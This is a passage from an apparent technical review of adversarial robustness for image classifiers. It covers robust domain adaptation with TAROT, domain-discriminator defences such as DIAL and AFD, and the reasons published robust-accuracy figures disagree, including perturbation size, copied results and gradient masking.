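The opponent can be f itself. In that case, if f has a margin of at least ρ on every clean source image, disp_S is 0 and rdisp_T is at least the share of target images whose predicted class an attacker can change. The discrepancy therefore measures instability as well as the gap between the domains. In the two-feature example with the linear extractor and ε = 0.04, the attack moved the target features exactly onto the source features and flipped every prediction. A domain discriminator could not detect this, but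 for a small enough ρ the new discrepancy takes its maximum value of 1, because it compares each perturbed image with its own original.

### The bound and its Lipschitz term

Let m_S(f) and m_T(f) be the average margin losses of f on clean source and clean target images, and let J be the ideal joint loss measured in the same way. Then

robust err_T(f) ≤ m_S(f) + d_rob(f) + J.

The proof resembles that of the Ben-David bound. Let h* be the classifier that achieves the ideal joint loss. If f misclassifies a perturbed target image, then either h* misclassifies the clean original or f's prediction on the perturbed image differs from h*'s prediction on the original. The robust error of f on the target is therefore at most rdisp_T(h*, f) + m_T(h*). On the source, disp_S(h*, f) is at most m_S(h*) + m_S(f). Adding the two inequalities and moving disp_S to the other side gives the bound.

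Perturbations enter this bound only through the discrepancy. In the bound of Wang and colleagues, an attack can also raise the ideal joint loss, but here J depends only on clean images. J can still be large. TAROT computes the discrepancy from the extractor's features, and if the extractor has matched the classes crosswise between domains, the discrepancy can be 0 while J is 1 for any label head on those features.

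For a finite sample, Yang and colleagues add terms that grow with the flexibility of the network and shrink with the number of images, and one more:

2εL/ρ.

L is the largest local Lipschitz constant of f on the target domain, that is, the largest ratio of the change in the scores to the size of the perturbation. A perturbation of size ε changes the scores by at most εL, the margin by at most 2εL, and the margin loss by at most 2εL/ρ. The standard sampling results apply to clean disparities, so the proof uses the term 2εL/ρ, which does not shrink with more data, to relate the perturbed disparity to the clean one.

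Robust pre-training should shrink this term, since adversarial training usually lowers the local Lipschitz constant and a network that begins with a low constant may keep one. On Office-Home's task of adapting from art to real-world photographs, Yang and colleagues measured an average constant of 6,654 after ordinary training on pseudo-labels and 1,015 after adversarial training with ε = 8/255. These measurements support using perturbations during adaptation, but they do not include a comparison of robust and ordinary pre-training.

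They also show how loose the bound is. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a constant of 1,015 makes the extra term about 64/ρ. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless ρ is above 64. The theorem uses the largest constant, which is at least as high as the average, so the extra term could be even larger. Like the practical bound of Wang and colleagues, this bound can guide the choice of what to train but gives no guarantee.

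### What a robust start changes

The experiments make a much better case for robust pre-training than the bound does. Yang and colleagues compared both starts for TAROT and for a simpler baseline, adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels. The table gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over the three Office-Home tasks with real-world photographs as the target:

| ε | Pseudo-labels, ordinary start | Pseudo-labels, robust start | TAROT, ordinary start | TAROT, robust start |
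|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.4 / 72.0 | 76.6 / 74.3 | 76.9 / 72.2 | 77.0 / 75.0 |
| 6/255 | 58.2 / 27.4 | 76.6 / 71.3 | 75.6 / 49.2 | 77.2 / 72.3 |
| 8/255 | 10.8 / 1.7 | 76.5 / 67.5 | 66.6 / 25.6 | 77.1 / 68.4 |
| 16/255 | 5.2 / 0.1 | 72.0 / 39.5 | 21.1 / 0.8 | 75.9 / 41.7 |

When perturbations are limited to 2/255, as in most of Wang and colleagues' tests, robust pre-training makes little difference. At 8/255, the pseudo-label baseline learns only with robust pre-training. At 16/255, TAROT also fails without it, reaching 21.1% clean and 0.8% robust accuracy. The robust networks were pre-trained with perturbations of only 1/255.

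The Lipschitz term does not explain this pattern well. It concerns the difference between a sample and the whole domain, but a clean accuracy of 5.2% suggests that the network barely fitted its training images. Yang and colleagues report that with large perturbations and an ordinary initialisation, the training loss sometimes does not fall at all. A robust initialisation may therefore help mainly by making optimisation feasible. A large pre-trained network can also be used without robust pre-training, as Desale and colleagues do with CLIP, but their different architecture and the lack of AutoAttack results rule out a direct comparison.

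### How TAROT trains

TAROT has a feature extractor with a robust start, a label head and an auxiliary head that plays the opponent. A separate teacher, adapted with ordinary MDD, stays fixed. For each batch, training goes through these steps:

1. The teacher assigns a pseudo-label ŷ to each clean target image x_T.
2. Ten steps of PGD find a perturbed copy x̃_T that raises the label head's loss on ŷ.
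3. The auxiliary head learns to agree with the label head on clean source images, and to disagree on x̃_T with the label head's answer to x_T.
4. The extractor and label head learn the source labels and the pseudo-labels of the perturbed images, while the extractor also works against the auxiliary head.

Let f(x) be the label head's class probabilities and y_S the label of a source image x_S. Let a be the probability that the auxiliary head, given x̃_T, assigns to the class that the label head predicts for x_T. Let L_aux be the auxiliary head's loss on x_S when the label head's prediction serves as the label. The full objective is

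L(f(x̃_T), ŷ) + α · [ L(f(x_S), y_S) + log(1 − a) − γ · L_aux ].

The auxiliary head maximises the last two terms. For example, lowering a from 0.9 to 0.2 raises log(1 − a) from −2.30 to −0.22. The extractor minimises the same terms, so a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient, as in DANN. The weight γ equals e^ρ and so sets the margin, while α weights the source labels and the alignment relative to the pseudo-labels.

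The objective differs from the theory in two ways. TAROT reuses the perturbations from step 2 for the discrepancy, which saves a second PGD search but may miss the perturbation that makes the two heads disagree most. The heads also swap roles. In the definition of d_rob, the opponent receives the clean image and f receives the perturbed one, while in training the auxiliary head receives the perturbed image.

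The source images stay clean, as the bound permits. When Yang and colleagues perturbed them too, average robust accuracy on Office-Home fell from 46.80% to 44.24% and clean accuracy fell from 68.29% to 67.63%. Lo and Patel had also found that perturbing source images was not worthwhile.

### Does alignment improve on pseudo-labels?

Setting α to 0 turns TAROT into the pseudo-label baseline with the same robust pre-training and the same kind of teacher. The table compares the two under AutoAttack. Figures in brackets are robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy, and the DomainNet row is an average over twenty tasks among five of its styles.

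| Target | ε | Pseudo-labels | TAROT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 16/255 | 88.03 / 82.95 (94%) | 89.31 / 83.27 (93%) |
| Office-Home | 16/255 | 66.00 / 44.38 (67%) | 68.29 / 46.80 (69%) |
| VisDA | 8/255 | 66.71 / 37.83 (57%) | 67.12 / 37.77 (56%) |
| DomainNet | 4/255 | 28.6 / 19.6 (68%) | 35.7 / 22.2 (62%) |

On Office-31 and VisDA, the extra terms changed target robustness by only 0.32 and −0.06 points. These differences are smaller than the variation between experiments, since the baseline scored 38.71% in a separate test on VisDA instead of 37.83%. RFA and SRoUDA did much worse than the baseline in these tests. Yang and colleagues emphasize in their conference abstract how well simple pseudo-labelling works after robust pre-training.

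At smaller perturbations, the published averages for Office-31 exaggerate TAROT's advantage. At ε = 8/255, the published average robust accuracy is 90.04% for TAROT and 88.35% for the baseline. But TAROT's six task scores average 88.8%, which reduces its lead from 1.7 points to 0.4. The high scores on this benchmark should also be read with some caution. An accuracy of 95.47% on webcam pictures corresponds to 759 of the collection's 795, so the test apparently covered the whole target domain, including the images used in robust training.

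On DomainNet, TAROT improves on the baseline by 7.2 points in clean accuracy and 2.7 under attack. Weak teachers are a likely reason. The baseline learns only from its teacher's labels, and most of those are probably wrong, since the resulting model classifies under 30% of images correctly. ARTUDA, which uses source labels and alignment but no fixed teacher, reached 33.6% clean accuracy, higher than the baseline, but only 12.0% under attack. A smaller share of correct answers survived the attack for TAROT than for the baseline, so TAROT's gain in robust accuracy came from classifying more images correctly before the attack.

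### Source and unseen domains

The largest differences appear on the source domain. After adaptation from VisDA's renderings to its photographs, the baseline scored 40.98% on clean renderings and 24.09% under AutoAttack, while TAROT scored 85.18% and 51.21%. Yang and colleagues take such results as evidence of "essentially domain-invariant" robust features. They also prove a bound on the source's robust error that contains twice the discrepancy and a Lipschitz term for the source.

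The gain cannot be attributed to alignment alone, because setting α to 0 also removes the labelled source images. The baseline's robust model never trains on renderings, so its low score on them is unsurprising. On the renderings, 59% of the baseline's correct answers and 60% of TAROT's survived the attack, so the doubling of robust accuracy reflects the doubling of clean accuracy. On Office-Home, with art as the source and photographs as the target, that share did rise, from 46% to 65% on the art images, even though TAROT never perturbed them in training. Separating the effect of alignment from that of the source labels would require a version with source labels but no alignment, which the published comparisons do not include.

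Unseen domains are a fairer test of invariance, since neither method trains on them. For each of Office-Home's twelve tasks, Yang and colleagues tested the models on the two styles used as neither source nor target, with ε = 8/255. Over these 24 tests, TAROT averages 47.8% clean accuracy and 25.8% robust accuracy, compared with 37.9% and 22.4% for the baseline. The robustness gain is modest but consistent, appearing in 22 of the 24 tests. It is much smaller than the gain in the paper's own averages because those include the source domain. RFA, which also trains on source labels, had 48.8% clean accuracy on the unseen styles but only 16.9% under attack.

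### Choosing the alignment weight

The best value of α varies widely between datasets. Yang and colleagues used 0.05 for Office-31, 0.1 for Office-Home and 1.0 for DomainNet. For VisDA, the main paper gives 0.5 but the supplement gives 0.1, and the published source scores match the supplement.

On DomainNet's task from clip art to photographs, raising the weight α from 0 to 1 steadily increased robust target accuracy from 28.68% to 31.73%. On VisDA, the same change lowered it from 38.71% to 35.48%. Robust accuracy on VisDA's source also fell after peaking at α = 0.1, reaching 34.32% at α = 1. Someone without target labels could measure this source decline but not the target decline, which began at the smallest weight tested.

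## Using a domain discriminator as a defence

A domain discriminator can also help defend a classifier trained on labelled images from a single domain. The clean images serve as the source domain and their perturbed copies as the target domain. The extractor learns features that make the two hard for the discriminator to tell apart. A perturbation can change a prediction only by changing the features, so alignment and robustness largely have the same goal in this setting.

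### Why the conflict eases

A slightly perturbed photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the perturbed copy can keep the label "cat". With labels in both domains, training can penalise an extractor that matches perturbed cats with clean dogs. The labels also make it possible to measure the current classifier's error on clean and on perturbed images. The ideal joint loss is at most the sum of these two errors. In unsupervised adaptation, the ideal joint loss cannot be measured because the target domain has no labels.

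Each perturbed image also has a known clean counterpart, so a loss can compare the two directly. Typical domain adaptation datasets don't contain such pairs. In a dataset of drawings and photographs, for example, the drawings aren't matched to particular photographs.

The clean and perturbed images have the same class frequencies, because every clean image contributes one perturbed copy. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound on error under perfect alignment, which is positive when class frequencies differ, is therefore zero here. Alignment can still conflict with accuracy, because if an attacker can turn two images of different classes into the same image, no classifier can label both correctly after the attack.

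### DIAL

Levi and colleagues built a defence called domain invariant adversarial learning (DIAL) on this idea. For each batch of images x with labels y, PGD first finds perturbed copies x′ that raise the classification loss. The discriminator plays no part in this search. The extractor and label head then minimise

L(f(x), y) + λ · R − r · D.

The first term is the classification loss on clean images. R is the robustness loss, which has two versions:

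- DIAL-CE uses L(f(x′), y), the classification loss on the perturbed copies.
- DIAL-KL uses KL(f(x′), f(x)), the same kind of consistency term as TRADES.

D is the domain loss from domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), with clean images as the source domain and their perturbed copies as the target domain. The discriminator is trained to lower D, while the feature extractor is trained to raise it through a gradient reversal layer.

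The reversal weight r starts small and rises to its full value as the main objective converges. On CIFAR-10, the full value was 2 for DIAL-CE, with λ = 1, and 4 for DIAL-KL, with λ = 6. On MNIST, it was 0.1. The best weight may therefore vary widely between datasets, as it did for TAROT, but here labelled validation images are available for choosing it.

Levi and colleagues justify the method with a bound adapted from a 2009 result by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh. Let S be the distribution of clean images and A that of perturbed ones, and let h*_S and h*_A be the classifiers in H with the lowest error on each. Then

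err_A(h) ≤ err_A(h*_A) + P_S[h ≠ h*_S] + P_S[h*_S ≠ h*_A] + disc(S, A).

For errors counted as right or wrong, the discrepancy disc(S, A) is half the HΔH-divergence, and the proof resembles that of the Ben-David bound.

DIAL's clean classification loss reduces the second term, and its discriminator is meant to reduce the fourth. The first and third terms depend on how well the available classifiers can handle both kinds of image.

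### How much the discriminator adds

Setting r to 0 turns DIAL-KL into TRADES, so comparing the two shows what the discriminator contributes. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 (just under 8/255) on the other datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | DIAL-CE | TRADES | DIAL-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
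| MNIST | 99.41 / 88.50 | 99.52 / 93.43 | 99.48 / 92.79 | 99.46 / 93.68 |
| SVHN | 89.90 / 45.25 | 92.88 / 46.52 | 90.35 / 49.50 | 90.66 / 51.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.10 / 51.52 | 89.59 / 49.85 | 84.92 / 53.08 | 85.25 / 53.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.73 / 24.12 | 60.77 / 23.51 | 58.24 / 24.92 | 58.47 / 25.87 |

The discriminator raised TRADES's robust accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points and hardly changed its clean accuracy. The gains are small but probably real, since Levi and colleagues report standard deviations below 0.2 points over three runs. On CIFAR-10, with the large network WideResNet-34-10, the gain shrank as the attack became stronger, from 1.83 points under 20-step PGD to 1.24 under 100-step PGD and 0.67 under AutoAttack.

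DIAL-CE mainly improved clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 4.5 points higher than that of standard adversarial training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.7 points lower. The discriminator can account for only part of this difference, because DIAL-CE also trains on clean images, which standard adversarial training does not. When Levi and colleagues removed only the discriminator, clean accuracy fell by 1.82 points and accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 2.5. They did not repeat this ablation with AutoAttack.

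They also tested attacks not used in training. Under PGD with the total length of the perturbation limited to 0.5, DIAL-CE scored 80.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.8% for adversarial training and 76.6% for TRADES. All three kept about 90% of their clean accuracy, so DIAL-CE led because it classified more clean images correctly. Its higher clean accuracy probably also explains its average lead of 4.7 points on common corruptions such as blur and noise.

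### Adversarial Feature Desensitization

Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, use separate updates instead of gradient reversal. Their method (AFD) gives the discriminator the true class of each image along with its features, and the discriminator returns a score s that should be high for clean images and low for perturbed ones. After PGD has perturbed a batch, training makes three updates:

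1. The extractor and label head lower the classification loss on the clean images.
2. The discriminator learns to separate clean features from perturbed ones.
3. The extractor alone changes so that the discriminator scores perturbed images as clean, by minimising the average of log(1 + e⁻ˢ) over them.

The third update uses the swapped-label loss from ADDA, so the extractor still gets a strong gradient when the discriminator tells the domains apart well. Because the updates are separate, they can have different learning rates. Bashivan and colleagues used 0.5 for the third and 0.1 for the other two.

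Unlike DIAL, AFD never trains its label head on perturbed images. It relies instead on a discriminator that takes each image's class into account. If perturbed cats have the same distribution of features as clean cats, and likewise for every other class, then the label head is equally accurate on perturbed and clean images. DIAL's discriminator ignores class, so it cannot detect when perturbed cats have the features of clean dogs and perturbed dogs have those of clean cats. DIAL has to prevent this through its robustness loss.

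The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ε = 0.031. The Wasserstein version of AFD avoids vanishing gradients by replacing the logarithmic losses with differences between average scores, a change borrowed from image generation.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.92% | 40.07% | 36.14% |
| TRADES | 81.94% | 53.30% | 43.48% |
| AFD | 86.82% | 44.35% | 34.46% |
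| AFD, Wasserstein version | 85.95% | 59.38% | 37.33% |

The Wasserstein version scored six points higher than TRADES under PGD but six points lower under AutoAttack. Its own score was 22 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which suggests that much of its apparent robustness came from gradients that mislead PGD.

The same doubt affects AFD's results at other perturbation sizes. The paper averaged scores over a range of ε and scaled them so that the maximum is 1. Under PGD, the Wasserstein version of AFD scored 0.56 and TRADES scored 0.32. Under AutoAttack, the Wasserstein version scored 0.24 and TRADES scored 0.25. On MNIST, AFD did slightly better than both baselines under AutoAttack, with 90.12%.

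Bashivan and colleagues expected AFD to give broader robustness because it minimises an upper bound on the robust error, while adversarial training minimises a lower bound. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the loss that adversarial training minimises can be too low. But AFD's discriminator is trained only on perturbations found by the same kind of search, so its estimate of the divergence can also be too low.

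### Class-aware adaptation and ATDA

*Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a discriminator with two outputs. One predicts whether features come from a clean or a perturbed image, and the feature extractor learns to make this prediction less accurate. The other predicts the class of perturbed images. The extractor learns to improve that prediction, which keeps perturbed features informative about their class, while the main label head trains only on clean images.

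With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.031, the method had 86.55% clean accuracy and 71.59% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 84.22% and 54.85% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it beat TRADES under PGD by only 0.13 percentage points. In the ablation, either output alone made the network much more robust than ordinary training. The domain output gave steadier results, while the class output alone sometimes failed under an iterative attack without a random start.

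Hou and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack, and their PGD attack looks weak. It reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 7.31%, while Levi and colleagues' attack at the same ε reduced theirs to 0%. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore poor evidence for the class-aware discriminator.

An older method, ATDA (adversarial training with domain adaptation), has no discriminator. Song, Wang and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* to improve adversarial training with FGSM, which takes little compute but can produce networks that resist few other attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, one such network scored 88.8% under FGSM and 7.4% under PGD at ε = 0.1.

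ATDA aligns the class scores of clean and perturbed images by matching their means and covariances. It also pulls each image's scores towards the centre of its own class and away from the centres of other classes. With these losses, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under PGD attacks rose to 68.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.9% to 85.5%.

Training on PGD images already solves much of this problem, and adding alignment to it helped less consistently. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255, the extra losses raised accuracy under PGD from 53.0% to 60.2%, but on Fashion-MNIST they lowered it from 76.5% to 75.5%.

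Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, doubt that ATDA's alignment helps at all. When they lowered ATDA's learning rate on MNIST, accuracy under PGD fell from 54.75% to 1.23%, although accuracy under FGSM rose. When they added ATDA's alignment losses to training on an iterative attack, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under that attack stayed the same or fell slightly, and accuracy under PGD fell. They were proposing a rival method, but their Fashion-MNIST result agrees with Song and colleagues'. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, Levi and colleagues measured ATDA's accuracy under AutoAttack at 40.08%, over eleven points lower than that of ordinary adversarial training.

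### Comparison with later results

More recent training methods have beaten these scores without a discriminator. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, both at ε = 8/255. DIAL-KL had reached 53.75% and 25.87% at almost the same ε.

Wu and colleagues used TRADES with a large vision transformer, millions of generated training images and very long training. The generated images mattered most in one of their tests. A smaller transformer trained only on real CIFAR-10 images scored 56.9% under 40-step PGD, while one trained on a mixture that was 90% generated scored 73.8%. This 17-point gain is far larger than any improvement from DIAL's discriminator under AutoAttack.

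The comparison is fairer between networks of similar size. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a fast form of adversarial training, while the best AFD network scored 37.33%. The class-aware method's 71.59% under PGD would have been remarkable if it had held under AutoAttack, since the best earlier CIFAR-10 score that Wu and colleagues list is 71.07%, from a far larger network.

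Robust accuracy has improved, but the trade-off with clean accuracy remains. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 models were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same design.

### Moving domains and unseen attacks

In ordinary adaptation, the target images stay the same throughout training. Here PGD computes new perturbations whenever the network changes, so the discriminator has to learn a changing target domain. The bound behind DIAL holds for any one set of perturbations, but a small discrepancy for the current set does not guarantee a small one for the next. The extractor can also make perturbed images look clean by giving PGD uninformative gradients, so that PGD finds only harmless perturbations. This would fit the large gap between AFD's results under PGD and AutoAttack, although Bashivan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

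A discriminator also compares only distributions, which can match even when every prediction has flipped, as in the earlier two-feature example with ε = 0.04. Levi and colleagues use plots to argue that DIAL gives an image and its perturbed copy similar features. But the plots compare each feature's average and spread over all clean images with those over all perturbed images, so they would show just as close a match in that example.

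Different attacks may also produce different domains. *AED-PADA* (2024), a method for detecting perturbed images, treats the image features from each attack as a separate domain and trains a network to recognise which attack produced an image. A discriminator trained only on PGD images may miss the differences that another attack creates. Bashivan and colleagues acknowledge that AFD is not guaranteed to work against attacks they did not test.

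A perturbed image still differs from a clean one even when that difference is hidden from the label head. In *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a separate set of features distinguishes the two. The paper proposes using these features as a detector that sends clean images to an ordinary network and perturbed ones to a robust network. This could recover accuracy on clean images, but an attacker who knows about the detector could try to fool it as well.

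### Direct pairwise penalties

Since every perturbed image has a clean partner, a penalty on the difference between the two could replace the discriminator. Bashivan and colleagues tried this on MNIST by adding the average distance between paired features to the classification loss. The network reached only about 80% robust accuracy and performed poorly against stronger and unseen attacks. But TRADES, which compares paired predictions instead of features, reached 94.81% under PGD in their experiments. A pairwise penalty can therefore work well, and Levi and colleagues' comparison suggests that adding a discriminator to it gains about one point.

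Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, found two reasons why a penalty on paired features may disappoint. It pulls the perturbed features towards the clean ones, which is useful, but it also pulls the clean features towards the perturbed ones, which can make the classes harder to separate. Treating the clean features as constants, as Lo and Patel did with clean predictions, removes the second pull. The other problem is that clean and perturbed images share batch normalisation statistics, which separate normalisation layers avoid during training. The table shows the effect of each change for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

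| Version | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct penalty | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| Clean features held constant | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% |
| Both changes | 85.51% | 49.30% |

Holding the clean features constant helped only when combined with separate normalisation. Waseda and colleagues suggest that without separate normalisation, it weakens the penalty too much. Their full method, which also penalises several layers and adds a small network to predict the clean features from the perturbed ones, reached 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES reached 81.25% and 48.54%, so the main gain was in clean accuracy.

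Making paired clean and perturbed features more similar did not by itself make the network more robust. The direct penalty gave the pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.9985, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. TRADES reached 0.9693 and the full method 0.9450, but both produced more robust networks than the direct penalty did.

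## Why published robustness figures disagree

Published robust accuracies for the same method on the same benchmark can differ by more than 60 percentage points. For RFA, which adapts a robustly pre-trained network using robust teachers, Huang and colleagues list 84.2% clean and 74.3% robust accuracy on Office-31, while Yang and colleagues list 77.0% and 9.3%. For SRoUDA, which adjusts its pseudo-labels using feedback from the source, Huang and colleagues list 87.3% and 75.8%, while Yang and colleagues list 74.6% and 44.2%. Most of these figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different things.

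### The size of the perturbations

The RFA and SRoUDA figures that Huang and colleagues list match those of Zhu and colleagues, who took RFA's from its original paper. Awais and colleagues, who developed RFA, tested with an ε of about 3/255, and Zhu and colleagues tested SRoUDA at 8/255, both with 20-step PGD. Yang and colleagues used AutoAttack at 16/255. They also repeated their experiments at smaller sizes, which makes it possible to trace the gap. Each cell gives clean accuracy on Office-31, followed by robust accuracy:

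| Method | Original paper | Yang, 4/255 | Yang, 8/255 | Yang, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFA | 84.2 / 74.3 | 81.3 / 76.1 | 78.9 / 55.0 | 77.0 / 9.3 |
| SRoUDA | 87.3 / 75.8 | 88.0 / 86.0 | 83.2 / 75.4 | 74.6 / 44.2 |
| ARTUDA | not reported | 75.7 / 73.5 | 63.6 / 56.5 | 43.4 / 24.2 |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, RFA did slightly better under AutoAttack than in its original test under PGD, so neither a poor re-implementation nor the change of attack can explain the 9.3%. The perturbation size can explain it, since RFA lost 67 points between 4/255 and 16/255 within one study.

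The cause is less clear for SRoUDA and ARTUDA, because Yang and colleagues raised ε in training and testing together. Clean accuracy helps separate the two effects because it is measured without an attack. As ε rose from 4/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell by 4 points for RFA, which uses no perturbations during adaptation, by 13 for SRoUDA and by 32 for ARTUDA. Large perturbations evidently damaged the training of SRoUDA and ARTUDA as well as making the test harder.

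The choice of ε changes which method looks more robust. RFA was 2.6 points more robust than ARTUDA at ε = 4/255 but 14.8 points less robust at ε = 16/255.

### The same ε, different results

At a perturbation size of 8/255, SRoUDA's average robust accuracy is 75.8% in the original paper by Zhu and colleagues and 75.4% in the later paper by Yang and colleagues. These averages are close only because larger differences on individual tasks cancel out. For adaptation from the better camera to Amazon pictures, Zhu and colleagues report 72.5% clean and 57.2% robust accuracy, while Yang and colleagues report 49.4% and 22.4%. From the webcam to the better camera, Yang and colleagues report the higher robust accuracy, 98.0% compared with 88.7%.

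The test images probably differed too. Each of Zhu and colleagues' SRoUDA scores matches a whole number of correctly classified images out of 62, 124 or 465, which would be two, four or fifteen images for each of the 31 classes. Yang and colleagues' scores are consistent with testing on the full domains of 498, 795 and 2,817 images. In a test set of 62 images, each image changes the score by 1.6 points, and a score of 88.7% has a standard error of about four points. Chance could explain much of the nine-point difference on the webcam task, but not the 35-point difference on the Amazon task.

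The attack also cannot explain the Amazon result, since clean accuracy differs by 23 points. Yang and colleagues started SRoUDA from a robustly pre-trained network, and their code may differ in other ways. Either could be responsible, but no experiment has tested them separately.

### ARTUDA on VisDA

ARTUDA trains a network so that its predictions on perturbed target images match its predictions on the clean originals. On VisDA, Wang and colleagues measured 58.9% clean accuracy and 46.2% under AutoAttack at 2/255. Yang and colleagues measured 10.7% and 0.0% at 8/255. A clean accuracy of 10.7% is close to random guessing, so training had failed in the second experiment, and a weaker test attack could not have raised the robust accuracy much.

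Part of the difference comes from the task. Wang and colleagues averaged over two directions, renderings to photographs and photographs to renderings, while Yang and colleagues tested only the first. The second seems much easier. Wang and colleagues' pseudo-label baseline scored 57.5% under AutoAttack on photographs and 69.6% on average, which implies about 82% on renderings.

The starting points also differed. Wang and colleagues started ARTUDA from a DANN already adapted to the target, so its predictions on clean inputs were useful from the beginning. Yang and colleagues started from a robust ImageNet network that had not yet adapted. This difference could matter a great deal for a method that learns from its own predictions, but nobody has tested whether it does.

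Perturbation size is the better-supported explanation. Lo and Patel designed ARTUDA to work without an adapted or robustly pre-trained starting model, and it reached 65.5% clean accuracy on photographs at an ε of 3. Yang and colleagues suggest that the predictions ARTUDA learns from get worse as the network becomes more robust, especially when ε is large. The decline on Office-31 fits this, although they did not measure prediction quality.

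### Copied figures

Copying scores from one paper to another can hide differences between tests. In their AutoAttack comparisons, Huang and colleagues give scores for ARTUDA, RFA and SRoUDA that are almost all identical to Yang and colleagues' results. Yang and colleagues limited perturbations to 8/255 on Office-31 and Office-Home and 4/255 on DomainNet. Huang and colleagues state only one limit for their own attacks, 0.1, which is about 25/255 on the usual scale. Rows in the same table may therefore describe attacks of very different sizes. Huang and colleagues also report RFA's robust accuracy on Office-31 as both 74.3% and 55.0%.

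On VisDA, Huang and colleagues also compared scores from different networks. Their own method, disentangled distillation, used a 101-layer ResNet, while the RFA score came from a 50-layer ResNet.

An arithmetic error also spread this way. For SRoUDA on Office-Home at 8/255, Yang and colleagues report average accuracies of 60.07% clean and 54.68% robust, but these are the scores for one task, from clip art to art. The averages over all twelve tasks are 66.8% and 61.3%. With the correct averages, the lead of their own method, TAROT, over SRoUDA falls from 9.1 points to 2.5. Huang and colleagues repeat the error, and correcting it reduces the lead of disentangled distillation over SRoUDA from 8.7 points to 2.1.

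### Undefended models as a check on the attack

A simple way to compare attacks is to run them on an undefended network, which a good attack should defeat almost every time. Two of the papers report a clean accuracy of 88.9% for undefended MDD on Office-31. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 0.4% in Zhu and colleagues' test, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, but only to 36.0% in Huang and colleagues' test, with a limit of 0.1. If both limits use the usual scale, the larger one permits every perturbation that the smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't be higher at 0.1 and Huang and colleagues' attack must have missed many harmful perturbations.

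Huang and colleagues' AutoAttack scores raise the same doubt. Their undefended CDAN scored 18.5% on Office-Home, whereas Wang and colleagues' undefended DANN scored only 0.4% at 2/255. An ordinary CDAN is unlikely to be that robust, so a fault in how the attack was applied is a more plausible explanation, though this is an inference from the scores.

An attack that uses the network's predictions in place of the true labels can also inflate robust accuracy, because it may push misclassified images into the correct class. If 30 of 100 images stay correctly classified under the attack, but it corrects ten others that the network had misclassified, measured robust accuracy is 40% instead of 30%.

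Huang and colleagues state that they used true labels in testing, so the choice of labels cannot explain why PGD raised the accuracy of their adversarially trained CDAN from 35.8% to 47.9% on the transfer from DSLR to Amazon images. Iterative FGSM also raised it, but by less.

### Masked gradients

A network has masked gradients if harmful perturbations exist but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. Rescaling the class scores alone can cause this. With two classes and the correct class's score higher by 2, the gradient of the loss with respect to that score has size 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. Multiplying both scores by 100 widens the gap to 200 and shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

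Multiplying a network's scores by 100 can raise its measured robust accuracy under PGD almost to its clean accuracy. The scaling doesn't change the network's prediction on any image, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before.

Several checks can reveal the problem, and each catches different failures:

- AutoAttack can still find harmful perturbations after such rescaling.
- More steps expose a search that stopped too early. They do not help when the gradient is exactly zero, since a thousand steps of zero still lead nowhere.
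- Transferred attacks use images perturbed against a different network. If they do more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack has failed.
- A larger ε must eventually defeat any classifier. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no network can do better than constant guessing.

Wang and colleagues increased the number of attack steps at ε = 2/255 and found that 20 were enough. This and their results under AutoAttack and at larger ε are good evidence against serious gradient masking in their experiments, although no finite set of attacks can rule it out.

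AutoAttack searches more thoroughly than PGD, which can also lower accuracy, so a gap between the two does not prove gradient masking. On Office-Home at ε = 16/255, Yang and colleagues measured RFA's accuracy at 20.5% under FGSM, 16.2% under 20-step PGD and 8.5% under AutoAttack. TAROT scored 57.3%, 54.0% and 46.8%. Switching from FGSM to AutoAttack more than halved RFA's score, but the five methods they compared ranked in the same order under all five attacks. Changing ε did reverse a ranking in their experiments.

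### Choosing settings with target labels

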